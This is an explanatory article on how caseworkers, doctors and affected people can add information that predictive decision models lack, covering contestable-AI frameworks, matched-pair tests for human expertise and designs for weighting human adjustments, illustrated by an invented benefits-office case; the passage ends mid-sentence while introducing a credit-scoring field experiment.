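# Interactive controls in human-AI decisions: how staff and affected people add what the model does not know

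## What interactive controls are and what a model cannot see

An interactive control is a feature that lets a person correct, supplement or override a predictive model's output, before or after that output becomes a decision. Public bodies and companies use such models to help decide who gets a loan, which benefit claims to investigate, who stays in jail before trial, which patient a nurse checks first and which online posts stay up. The models work from recorded data, but the staff who handle a case and the person it concerns sometimes know things that were never recorded. An interactive control lets them use that knowledge. The term comes from research on contestable AI, meaning AI systems that are open and responsive to dispute, and in particular from the framework in *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a paper by design researchers at Delft University of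 Technology.

### From a prediction to a decision

In an invented case, a woman receives a benefit that shrinks as her income rises. She has earned about 900 euros a month for a year, but in March the payroll data show 1,700. A model that scores claims for the benefits office flags hers as probably improper, meaning that the office would be paying her money she has no right to. The model lacks two relevant facts. The woman knows that the extra 800 euros was back pay for hours her employer had not paid in the autumn, and under this office's rules back pay does not reduce a claim. Her caseworker does not know about the back pay, but has handled a dozen claims from people at the same firm and knows that it often reports wages late.

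The woman is the *subject*, the person the decision is about. The caseworker is the *controller*, the member of staff who handles the case and can change the outcome. (In data protection law, "data controller" has a different meaning, the organisation responsible for the data.) *Private information* is anything either of them knows that helps predict the outcome and that the model does not take into account. It need not be secret. A letter about the back pay in the office's own files would still count as private information if the model takes no input from letters.

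The flag has not affected her yet, because it is only a prediction. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, insist on keeping predictions separate from decisions. In machine learning, a prediction estimates a fact that the person acting does not yet know. That fact may be in the present (is this claim improper?) or the future (will this borrower repay?). The estimate affects her only when a rule or a person uses it to stop the payment.

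Their loan example shows how much room there is between the two. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that an applicant repays, $\alpha$ the bank's profit if that happens, $\beta$ its loss if the applicant defaults, and $\gamma$ what the bank would earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending pays on average when $p\alpha - (1-p)\beta$ exceeds $\gamma$, which gives the rule

$$\text{lend if } p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

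In a hypothetical example, a bank makes a profit of 100 if a loan is repaid, loses 900 if it isn't, and has an alternative worth 20. The bank should lend only if the probability of repayment is above 0.92, so it turns away an applicant with a score of 0.90. If it raises its interest rate until the profit is 200, the threshold drops to about 0.84 and the same applicant gets the loan, although the score is still 0.90.

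This matters for controls because staff can depart from a model for two different reasons. An *override* is a final decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The caseworker who overrides the flag because of the employer's late reporting is using private information and thinks the probability is wrong. A colleague who overrides it because stopping a poor household's money in winter seems too harsh is not using private information, and may accept the probability but disagree about the costs. An *adjustment* is narrower. It changes the model's score to account for private information, and may or may not change the decision.

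### The contestable AI framework

To build their framework, Alfrink and colleagues searched an academic database for work from 2016 to 2021 on AI, dispute and design. They followed citations to and from the papers they found, and collected every concrete mechanism that might make a system easier to challenge. They kept nineteen sources after screening and drew from them six development practices, such as outside oversight and monitoring after launch, and five system features. The right-hand column below applies each feature to the back-pay case.

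| Feature | Who uses it | What it is for | In the back-pay case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers create them | Limiting what the system can do alone | No payment stops unless a second model, run by another body, agrees |
| Interactive controls | Controllers, sometimes subjects | Changing the output or the data behind it | The caseworker marks the 800 euros as back pay |
| Explanations | Mainly subjects, also controllers | Understanding and justifying a decision | A letter names the March income as the reason for the flag |
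| Requests for human review | Subjects, and third parties acting for them | Having a person reconsider a decision | A welfare adviser asks the office to restore the payment |
| Tools for scrutiny | Subjects and third parties | Inspecting the system as a whole | A journalist reads the model's published error rates |

Under interactive controls the framework gathers several activities. Person and system can *negotiate* the final decision, an idea from the study of human-computer interaction, where "mixed-initiative" systems share control with their users. A user can *correct* or *override* what the system decided. Where the organisation does not allow a direct override, users may still have indirect influence if they can *supplement* the data with facts about the context. And corrections can *feed back into training*, so that developers use them to improve the model. If forty caseworkers note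 over a year that one firm reports wages late, somebody can add that to the model's inputs, and the caseworkers' knowledge stops being private information. (Which of these forms an office should choose, and who should have the last word, is a separate problem.)

Alfrink's doctoral thesis, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), places the control more exactly, between prediction and decision. The controller or the subject receives the model's prediction, adds to or changes the input, and gets an updated prediction back. Alfrink's reason is that either of them may have information the AI lacks, as the back-pay case illustrates. The 2022 framework also includes overriding decisions the system has already made. This broader reading seems more useful, because in a fully automated system the decision can follow the prediction within a second, and a caseworker who reverses it the next morning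 is still exercising control.

Explanations are easy to confuse with controls, partly because the same screen often carries both. An explanation passes information from the system to a person, and a control passes it the other way. The woman could receive a flawless explanation of how the March figure raised her score and still lose her money if nobody can enter the words "back pay" anywhere. She still needs the explanation, because unless someone tells her that March was the problem, she has no reason to mention the autumn. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being asked, also distinguishes making a system intelligible from letting people shape what it does next. It cites a finding that people can feel more in control even when the controls have no effect on the system's behaviour, which should worry anyone who evaluates controls by survey.

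A control lets the person who holds the information change the input or the outcome directly, whereas a request for human review asks somebody else to reconsider, normally after the decision has taken effect, and the organisation should answer it. *Contestation*, a subject's challenge to whether a decision was correct, is a request of this kind. Alfrink and colleagues hold that it takes more than supplying a missing fact. The subject and the controller have to exchange arguments, including arguments about why the decision was a good one, and the controller must have the authority to reverse it. They also cite a warning from the legal scholar Marco Almada, which applies to every kind of review, that a human at the end of the chain may be a poor safeguard if they cannot draw on more information than the system supplied. A reviewer who opens the woman's file, sees only the 1,700 euros and confirms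 the flag has not checked it against any new information.

How well does the framework hold up? Its account of interactive controls draws on five of the nineteen sources, against thirteen for explanations and fourteen for human review. Only built-in safeguards have fewer, with two. The researchers say themselves that many of the underlying papers did not rest on tested interventions and that they had not validated the framework in practice. It also assumes that people have time to intervene, which rules out something like shared control of a self-driving car. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, are blunter and describe it as resting on theoretical claims without empirical grounding. (Alfrink is one of the co-authors.)

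In one step towards practice, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) ran five workshops with 18 professional designers, reported in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*. They gave the designers an illustrated version of the framework and asked them to redesign a model that Amsterdam had planned to use for spotting illegal holiday lets. Of the ten concepts the designers produced, three fully featured interactive controls and a fourth did so partly. In those sketches, enforcement staff could adjust a risk score and record why, with the original prediction kept on file in case a fine followed, and residents could answer a neighbour's report or correct the data about their home. One group argued for getting the case right before the fine, because correcting a mistake afterwards takes so much effort even when help is easy to reach. The concepts are drawings, each produced in under an hour, for a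 system the city never fully piloted. They show that designers can work with the idea, but not whether it reduces errors.

### Why the model lacks the information

The simplest reason a model lacks information is that nobody recorded it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that institutions collect most of their data to run their own affairs. Hospitals, for instance, record what they need for billing, so models meant to find the sickest patients often predict future cost instead. A sick person who rarely sees a doctor runs up small bills and looks healthy. Even when staff ask detailed questions, much of the answer can fail to reach the model. The VI-SPDAT, an American tool for allocating scarce housing, involves an hour-long conversation between a caseworker and a homeless client, yet evaluations suggest that its results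 may miss how vulnerable particular people are.

Alfrink describes a clearer example, parking enforcement in Amsterdam. Cars with cameras drive through the city, software reads the number plates of parked vehicles, and the system checks whether each driver has paid or holds a permit. Some drivers have stopped only to unload at the kerb, which can exempt them from the fine, but payment databases don't record this. The city realised this only after launching the system. It then added a human inspector, who checks four photographs of each detected violation, and a website where drivers can see the images and object. Couriers and parents dropping off small children stop at the kerb far more often than most people, so they would be wrongly flagged far more often.

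The same cameras can also put false information in the record, because the software sometimes misreads a plate. This is arguably worse than missing information, since a caseworker can at least see that a field is empty and ask about it. False information could also enter the holiday-let model, which started from residents' reports. The workshop designers worried that people would report neighbours they were quarrelling with.

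Other information arises after the organisation collected its data. A claimant loses a job on the 20th, but the model scores the claim on figures from the 1st. Old training data can cause a similar error in thousands of cases at once. Liu and colleagues adopt the term "zombie predictions" for risk scores that do not reflect recent reforms. If a court starts offering services that reduce rearrests before trial, a model trained on data from earlier years will overstate defendants' risk. A judge who knows about the new services has private information, but retraining the model would be better than having judges correct the same error by hand in every case.

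Real cases do not always fit clearly into one category. If the woman's payroll entry has no field for the period in which she earned the money, the back pay was never recorded. If there is such a field and the employer typed "March", the employer recorded the period wrongly. The distinction is still useful because people need a place to add a missing fact, a way to change a false entry, and a reason to recheck the date of a stale one. No control can supply some of what a model does not know. Whether a defendant will turn up in court next month depends partly on things that have not happened yet, so neither the judge nor the defendant can enter them.

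Whether a control is worth building depends on what the person knows that the model does not. Liu and colleagues suggest asking early on whether the person is likely to have additional or different information from what went into the model. If not, and if nothing requires a person to make the final decision, they expect automation to do better on average, because decades of comparisons have found that people given the same facts as a statistical model tend to do worse.

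### Two kinds of error, and an invented benefits office

A *false positive* is acting against someone when the organisation should not, such as stopping the payment of a claimant who was entitled to it. A *false negative* is failing to act when it should, such as paying an improper claim. Most models produce a score, and the organisation picks a threshold above which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more improper claims but also stops payments to more honest claimants. Organisations set thresholds based partly on how much harm each kind of error does and partly on how many cases their staff can handle.

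A weak model can miss many real cases while also raising too many alerts. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Moving the alert threshold reduces one of these failures but increases the other. Adding good information can reduce both, which is the main attraction of an interactive control.

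To put numbers on this, imagine a benefits office that handles 1,000 claims a month, of which 100 are improper. Its model flags 150.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 70 | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Proper claims | 80 (false positives) | 820 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

If the office stops every flagged payment and pays everything else, it makes 80 + 30 = 110 errors. The model is still useful, because a flagged claim has a 47% chance of being improper, against 3.5% for an unflagged one. But 80 of the people it flags, more than half, have done nothing wrong, including the woman with the back pay.

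An office that flagged nobody would make only 100 errors, ten fewer than the office with the model. So counting errors is not enough to decide whether the model is worth having. The model is better than flagging nobody if paying an improper claim is at least about 1.15 times as bad as stopping a proper one, and someone has to make that judgement openly. A real office also would not know the figure of 30, because if it investigates only flagged claims, it never learns which of the others were improper. Researchers call this problem, in which outcomes are visible for only some decisions, *selective labels*. For example, a bank sees repayment only on the loans it granted.

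The table also shows the limits of what a control can do. If caseworkers review only the 150 flagged claims, perfect information would let them clear all 80 proper ones, cutting the month's errors from 110 to 30. If they decided every flagged claim wrongly, clearing the 70 improper ones and stopping the 80 proper ones, errors would rise to 180. The 30 missed claims stay missed either way, because no caseworker opens them and the people being overpaid have little reason to write in.

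## Testing whether people know something the model does not

Caseworkers' reviews may reduce the invented benefits office's errors or add to them, depending on what the caseworkers know. The office can use old cases to investigate what they know before it builds any control. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows why the office shouldn't keep caseworkers in the process only if they were right more often than the model.

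In one simulation, an outcome depends on two factors, only one of which appears in the data. An algorithm sees the recorded factor and uses it perfectly. An expert sees both factors but registers only whether each is above or below average, and forecasts inconsistently. The algorithm's mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) is 1.33, against 2.67 for the expert. Even the most favourable rescaling of the expert's forecasts only reduces their error to 1.92. But those forecasts contain information about the unrecorded factor, which no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. An office that compared only these errors would automate the task and lose that information.

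### The matched-pair test

The researchers' alternative is to compare the expert with luck, among cases that look identical on paper. It works like this:

1. Pick pairs of past cases with the same recorded data.
2. Count the errors in the expert's judgments on those cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgments, so that each case gets the judgment meant for the other. Count the errors again.
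4. Repeat step 3 many times, and note how often a shuffled set does as well as the real one.

If the expert uses nothing beyond the recorded data, two cases with the same data are interchangeable, and swapping the expert's judgments between them should not make the judgments systematically worse. The hypothesis to reject is that, among cases with the same recorded data $X$, the expert's judgment $\hat{Y}$ carries no information about the outcome $Y$ ($Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$). If swapping nearly always adds errors, the expert must be responding to something outside $X$.

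Suppose the benefits office finds 20 pairs of claims with matching records. Each pair contains one proper and one improper claim, and in each the caseworker stopped one payment and let the other through. The caseworker stopped the right one in 15 pairs. The other five pairs contain two errors each (a proper claim stopped and an improper one paid), which makes 10 errors on 40 claims. Random swapping gives 20 errors on average. To do as well as the caseworker, a shuffled set has to come out right in at least 15 pairs, which is as likely as getting at least 15 heads in 20 tosses:

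$$\frac{15504 + 4845 + 1140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} = \frac{21700}{1048576} \approx 0.021.$$

Guessing would do that well about 2% of the time, so this is decent evidence that the caseworker knows something the records lack.

Twenty such pairs are hard to find. A pair contributes nothing if both claims are proper or if the caseworker treated both alike, because swapping then leaves the error count unchanged. Even if the office could match all 150 of a month's flagged claims perfectly, which is unrealistic, it would have only 75 pairs. About 37 of those would contain exactly one proper claim, and the caseworker might have treated the two claims differently in roughly half of them, leaving about 20 usable pairs.

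The test result does not depend on which kind of error the office considers worse, because every swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one false positive and one false negative together. A caseworker also can't get a good result by being lenient. One who thinks it harsh to stop poor households' money will clear more claims, but this doesn't help them tell which of two identical-looking claims is proper.

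### Emergency doctors and a risk score

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. An emergency doctor had to admit each patient or send them home. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. The benchmark was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk from 0 to 23 based on nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease.

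The doctors were right less often than a simple rule would have been. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed it, and made the right decision 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scores above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and still caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

The researchers then found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions changed nothing, as expected when doctors admit nearly everybody. In the other 44, the doctors had admitted the right patient 42 times. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand did as well. So although the doctors did worse than a simple cut-off, they evidently knew things about their patients that the score leaves out. The researchers mention blood thinners as one possibility. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely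 but are not part of the score, and a patient's electronic record may not list them, but a doctor can ask.

Tests on small samples can miss this kind of knowledge. When the researchers used only 100 pairs, six were informative and the doctors were right in five. Chance alone would produce a result that good about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. In a separate simulation, the test missed an expert who was right in 70% of informative pairs about half the time with 20 pairs and about a fifth of the time with 40.

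The test gives false positives when the paired cases are too different. In another simulation, the expert had no private information, but the researchers paired all 500 cases, even when the remaining ones were dissimilar. The test detected private information every time. If the office pairs a claimant who earned 900 euros with one who earned 1,700, for example, the caseworker can tell them apart by reading the payroll field, without any private information.

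An analyst with too few exact matches can pair cases by the model's score instead of its inputs. For the doctors, this gave a similar result, with 36 right and 3 wrong among 1,000 pairs. But it shows only that the doctors add something to this particular score, and a better model built on the same nine facts might add it too. That may be all an office needs to know if it cannot replace its model.

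### Finding the cases where judgment helps

A positive result shows that caseworkers know something the model does not, but not which claims the office should send them. Grouping cases with identical records does little to identify those claims. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found 669 different combinations of the nine facts among 2,893 of the same emergency patients. Most combinations covered only a handful of people, too few to judge a doctor's skill.

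Their way round this is *algorithmic indistinguishability*, an idea that Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, also develop. Instead of demanding identical records, they look for groups of cases that no available model can usefully tell apart. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models that the organisation could realistically use. A group $S$ is $\alpha$-indistinguishable if, for every model $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$,

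$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha.$$

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. So within the group, every model's predictions are almost unrelated to the outcomes. The models are useful for sorting cases into groups, but not for telling apart the cases within a group. If an expert's judgments still track the outcomes within a group, the organisation should use them there. Otherwise, it can use the group's average without consulting the expert.

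The researchers prove that using the expert in this way lowers the mean squared error by at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$ compared with any model in the class, where the covariance is taken within the group. In an invented example, half the claims in a group are improper and no model can tell them from the rest, so $\alpha$ is zero. The best model predicts 0.5 for every claim, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Suppose a caseworker would stop half of these claims and is right about 75% of them. The office can then predict 0.75 for the claims the caseworker would stop and 0.25 for the rest, which lowers the error to 0.1875. The covariance is 0.125, so the guaranteed improvement is $4 \times 0.125^2 = 0.0625$, which equals the actual improvement.

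Alur and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, with three radiologists and eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to spot atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But for 148 of the X-rays, all eight models predicted a collapse, so their predictions could not distinguish these patients from one another. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of those 42, the second 20 and the third 8.

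The radiologists' readings add real information, but handing all 148 patients to a radiologist would hardly reduce the number of errors, and with the second radiologist it would increase it. The models made 42 errors in this group by calling everybody positive. The radiologists made 41, 51 and 41, including 17, 29 and 7 missed cases out of 106. When the first radiologist sees no collapse, the chance that the patient has one drops from 72% to 49%. That is useful for a hospital to know, but it isn't enough to justify sending the patient home.

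The radiologists saw only the X-ray that the models saw, so they add a different reading of it, which a stronger model could in principle learn. A wider class $\mathcal{F}$ partly guards against this. In another experiment from the same paper, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. Here $\mathcal{F}$ contained every decision tree up to five levels deep. The resulting predictor was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best set of human guessers, but the human guesses were still informative within every group of photographs that the trees could not separate.

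For the emergency patients, Alur and colleagues used all decision trees up to three levels deep and got seven groups. The doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within these groups, most strongly in one. But adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients only reduced the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers got better results by consulting doctors selectively. One rule used the doctor's judgment for a single group of patients and decided the other 86% of cases automatically. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0% for the doctors. But it also caught fewer of the patients who did need care, 97.4% against 99.7%. Clinical guidelines recommend at least 99%, so the researchers warn against using it. The figures probably make the rule look somewhat better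 than it is, because the researchers picked it after testing all 2,187 possible rules on the same 724 patients.

### How much information goes unused

The matched-pair test detects private information, but it doesn't measure what the information is worth. For that, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, imagine an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how each piece of information relates to the outcome and always chooses the best action. Let $R(V)$ be the average payoff this person would get from seeing information $V$, and let $D$ be the decisions that somebody has already made. The value of $V$ on top of $D$ is

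$$R(D \cup V) - R(D).$$

The idea is that any information people use must show in their decisions, so they have not used whatever information $V$ can still add to those decisions.

Suppose the office's caseworkers stopped 60 claims, 40 of them improper, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. An ideal decision-maker who saw only those decisions would let them stand and make 20 errors. The office's files also contain letters from 15 of the 60 claimants explaining an unusual payment, and 13 of those 15 claims were proper. An ideal decision-maker who also saw the letters would pay all 15 (two errors) and stop the other 45 (seven errors). Using the letters would therefore prevent 11 errors per 60 stopped claims, so the caseworkers either aren't reading them or don't believe them. A reduction near zero would have meant that the letters were useless or that the caseworkers were already making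 full use of them.

The formula can measure what either side adds to the other. Someone designing a control would take the model's predictions as $D$ and the caseworkers' judgments as $V$, to see how much the staff could add to the model. Guo and colleagues made both comparisons on chest X-rays, using five image models and radiologists' written reports, and found that each side had information the other lacked. They used blood tests to determine the true outcome. In the X-ray study by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, the true outcome was set by a majority vote of five other radiologists, so any habits that radiologists share would have counted as accuracy. The blood-test result makes it less likely that shared habits account for all the information radiologists seemed to add.

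People use much less of the available information than an ideal decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the judgments of 5,524 people who had tried to tell genuine videos from deepfakes. People's own judgments contained about 15% of the available information value, and a model's predictions contained about 65%. People's final answers after seeing those predictions contained only about 30%.

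The researchers also ran an experiment in which 421 people guessed house prices, first alone and then with a model's help. They labeled two of the six facts about each house "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants could learn little from them. One model used these two facts and the other did not, but the researchers made the two models about equally accurate overall. By their measure, the model with the extra facts had roughly twice as much potential to help. In practice, it reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, only slightly more than the other model's 5.96. Highlighting the facts that carried the missing information increased the reduction for the model with the extra facts to 6.94 points. Because the researchers created the information gap themselves, the experiment is a proof of concept and offers little evidence of how caseworkers would behave.

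An earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), suggests designing explanations around this gap, to draw attention to signals the model has used and the person has not. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies the measure to written text by training language models to point out signals missed in existing decisions. That would suit an office with a backlog of unread letters, but it would not help a claimant who never wrote one, because the calculation covers only signals that somebody has observed and recorded.

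### College advisers who act on what they learn

The experts discussed so far made predictions, or something close to predictions. Most staff also act on the case, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University, where software flags students who may run into trouble and an adviser then decides how to help.

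The data come from a randomised trial of 1,037 students who started in 2016. About half got intensive advising from a small, specially trained team, supported by the alerts. After four years their grades were 0.16 points higher on average, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of eleven participating institutions to see significant benefits. The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so it can't separate the advisers' effect from that of the alerts.

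The 2025 study therefore compares students within the group that got the programme. The programme's five advisers had logged 5,269 meetings, marked what they did on a list of 20 interventions, and written 1,888 comments. After data cleaning, 424 students and 3,507 meetings remained. The researchers paired students who had similar records at enrolment, such as school grades and test scores, and adapted the swapping test to check whether the advisers' actions were related to how students later did.

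Five of the 20 interventions were linked to grades or staying enrolled, though only just, with p-values between 0.040 and 0.050 after correction for multiple tests. Developing a degree plan was linked to high grades, and recommending a schedule to staying enrolled. Correcting a schedule, warning about slow progress and telling the student to book an appointment were all linked to low grades. Advisers would naturally give this advice to students in difficulty, so the link doesn't mean the advice did harm.

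These five types make up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly targeted with information no algorithm had. This estimate looks generous because it counts every instance of the five types. More fundamentally, Schechtman and colleagues prove that data like these cannot establish expert targeting. An action counts as expert targeting only if it helps, the adviser chose it because of outside information, and it helps more because of what that information revealed. Other explanations can produce the same correlations. For example, students who already plan to come back next term are likely to ask for help with next term's schedule.

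The researchers also did not have the risk scores that advisers could see, and they did not match students on grades earned since enrolment. An adviser who only reacted to last term's bad marks could therefore seem to have private information, even though those marks were in the university's records.

The comments are more convincing. One adviser made a timetable with classrooms close together for a student whose health made long walks difficult. Another agreed that a student could drop a maths course and take it in the summer, when they could give it proper attention, but pressed a different student who just wanted a "break" from maths to take the class anyway. Enrolment data don't include these details, so the advisers did use information the algorithm lacked, though it remains unclear whether this improved the students' results. The university could record some of the advisers' information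 and feed it to the model without their help. In the notes on appointment requests, 109 of the 166 reasons that the researchers coded concerned low engagement, typically a student who had missed an appointment or never made one.

### When half the outcomes are missing

Georgia State could see every student's grades, but many organisations face the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that this problem arises because the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process that an organisation wants to improve.

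The matched-pair test can use only pairs in which the person decided differently on the two matched cases. For a bank, each such pair is one granted loan and one refused loan, and the bank has no outcome for the refused one. It therefore can't run the test, however many old loans it has on file.

Filling the gap by assuming that uninvestigated claims are proper can give a perfect score to a caseworker who knows nothing. This can happen if the benefits office investigates flagged claims only when the caseworker stops them, and records the rest as proper. A caseworker who decides by tossing a coin might stop 75 of the 150 claims, of which about 35 turn out to be improper. About 35 of the other 75 are improper too, but the office records them as proper. When the office runs the test, the improper claim in every informative pair is the one the caseworker stopped, because the office never finds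 improper claims anywhere else.

Missing outcomes can also hide what staff know. If a loan officer turns down the applicants who are about to lose their jobs, the defaults never happen, and the bank's data don't show what the officer knew.

The emergency-room study mostly avoids this problem, because the hospitals saw what happened to admitted patients and which discharged patients came back, and the emergency doctors usually did not decide the later treatment themselves. Some bias probably remains. A discharge counts as correct if the patient later went to a hospital outside the system, or recovered at home without the urgent treatment they would have received if admitted. Both cases make the doctors look better than they were, as with the coin-tosser, though presumably by far less.

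The benefits office can avoid the problem by drawing a random sample of flagged claims, having caseworkers write down a judgment on each, and then investigating every claim in the sample regardless of the judgment. This takes up investigators' time. The equivalent is more expensive for a bank, which would have to lend to some people it expects to default.

### If the test finds nothing

A test that fails to find private information may have had too few informative pairs, as the simulations showed. It will also find nothing if the staff don't act on what they know. Caseworkers who confirm every flag produce no informative pairs, whether they know nothing the model doesn't, are overworked or are unwilling to contradict it. It helps to collect their judgments before they see the model's output. Pooling caseworkers can also hide private information. If only one in ten knows the local employers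 well, the pooled test can miss what that person knows.

If there are many well-matched pairs, the outcomes are complete and the judgments vary, a negative result suggests that these people, working as they do now, add little to the recorded data for predicting this outcome. Giving them an override button would then mostly add noise. Alur and colleagues still caution against treating the result as a recommendation to automate, because there can be reasons other than accuracy to want a human decision-maker. A positive result does not guarantee that a control will help either, and staff overrides in courts, lending and child welfare have a mixed record.

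Even a solid negative result applies only to the people whose judgments were tested. If the office tests its caseworkers and finds no sign that they know something the model does not, its claimants still might. The woman with the back pay, for example, knows something that her caseworker does not. To test claimants, the office could ask a sample of those flagged for a short written explanation, investigate all of their claims, and check whether the explanations help separate proper from improper claims that the model cannot tell apart. The theory in Alur and colleagues supports such a test because it covers free text as well as yes-or-no judgments.

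## Choosing the form of the control and who has the last word

Suppose the benefits office has run its tests and found that its caseworkers know something useful. It still has to decide when their knowledge enters the process and whether the caseworker or the system makes the final decision. The table lists seven forms of control, roughly in the order they take effect.

| Form | What it can carry | What it leaves on record | How it fails |
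|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | A fact that has a field but a wrong value, such as the month in which the woman earned the 800 euros | The old value, the new value and who changed it | No field exists for the fact, or the new value is wrong too |
| Add an input | A fact that has no field yet, such as "this is back pay" | A new item of data, which developers can later use for training | The model has no past cases that show what the new fact means |
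| Adjust the score | An estimate, such as a caseworker's sense that one firm's wage data are unreliable | The score before and after, and a reason only if the screen demands one | The estimate is biased or noisy, or counts something the model has already counted |
| Move the threshold | A judgement about costs or staff capacity | One number and the date it changed | It affects every claim near the line, so it cannot carry a fact about one claimant |
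| Override the result | Anything, reduced to a yes or a no | A decision that differs from the recommendation | Nobody can tell new information from a disagreement about costs |
| Refer the case to a person | Whatever that person can find out in the time available | A person's decision, ideally with reasons | The wrong cases go to review, or the reviewer sees only the model's data |
| Exchange views over several rounds | Partial beliefs from both sides, which each revises in turn | A transcript | It takes time, and the two sides can agree without pooling what they know |

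Correcting an input treats people consistently. Once the caseworker moves the 800 euros from March to the autumn, the model scores the woman like anyone else with the same record, whichever caseworker made the change. Adding an input, such as a field for back pay, is difficult because no past claim has an entry in it, so the model cannot have learned how much an entry should lower the score. Until enough cases build up, someone has to write a rule. That is easy for back pay, which the office already excludes from income, but a rule for "this employer often reports late" would be mostly guesswork.

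An unrestricted override gives staff the last word, but they may make little use of the model. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool recommending an employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool's recommendations.

Researchers know much more about the simple forms than about the last one in the table. *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 105 studies in which people made decisions with AI advice. Simple arrangements were the most common, and people often only chose from a menu or clicked a button.

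### How much weight to give an estimate

A caseworker who corrects a field using a payslip is entering a fact, but an adjustment to a score is usually an estimate, and the office has to decide how far to trust it.

Imagine that the model forecasts how much of a claimant's income counts against the benefit. Let $U$ be the private factor, the part of that income that the model misses and the caseworker knows something about. In units of 100 euros, $U$ has mean zero and variance 25, so the model is right on average but typically misses by about 500 euros. The caseworker reports

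$$R = U + 3 + e,$$

where 3 is a steady tendency to overstate the figure by 300 euros, and $e$ is random noise with mean zero and variance 9, unrelated to $U$. The loss is the squared gap between $U$ and the value the system uses for it. (Any error that neither side can foresee adds the same amount to every design, so the figures below omit it.)

With no control, the system uses zero, and the expected loss is the variance of the private factor:

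$$E[U^2] = 25.$$

If the system adopts the report whole, $U$ cancels and only the caseworker's errors remain. The noise averages zero, so the cross term disappears:

$$E[(U-R)^2] = E[(3+e)^2] = 3^2 + 9 = 18.$$

In the third design, the system subtracts the bias of 3 and multiplies what is left by a weight $w$. The expected loss is then

$$E[(U - w(U+e))^2] = 25(1-w)^2 + 9w^2.$$

A higher weight uses more of the caseworker's knowledge but also lets in more of the noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives $50(1-w) = 18w$, so the best weight is $w = 25/34$, or about 0.74. The loss at that weight is $25 \times 9/34 \approx 6.6$.

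If a caseworker reported that the model's estimate was 1,000 euros too low, the system would raise it by about 515 euros. It subtracts 300 euros and multiplies the remaining 700 by 25/34. The system therefore sets the final number, which caseworkers may resent.

Removing the bias without shrinking the report would lower the loss from 18 to 9. Shrinking the report without removing the bias would lower it to about 10.5, at the best weight of 25/43. So an office that can make only one of the two corrections still gets most of the benefit. Adopting reports whole is riskier, because with a bias of 4 instead of 3 the loss would be $16 + 9 = 25$, the same as with no control, and any larger bias would make the control harmful.

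The third design depends on knowing the bias and the two variances. The office can estimate them only by comparing past reports with outcomes, and a new caseworker has no past reports. Caseworkers may also change how they report, depending on how they weigh the model's advice against their own view. If they notice the discount and add another 300 euros to make up for it, the expected loss rises from 6.6 to about 11.5.

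A payslip that proves the amount has no bias or noise, so the right weight for it is one. It makes sense to use separate channels for documented facts and estimates, so that a documented fact fully replaces the input while an estimate gets only the weight its past accuracy supports.

### The slider experiment

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a large field experiment on something close to the second design, in which the system accepts whatever the person enters. The researchers worked with Credit2B, which scores the creditworthiness of businesses for suppliers that lend to their customers by letting them pay later. Credit2B's neural network gave each borrower a score from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit line, the most the supplier should lend. Many of the people making the loans needed this recommendation for the paperwork, and their employers restricted how far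 they could depart from it.

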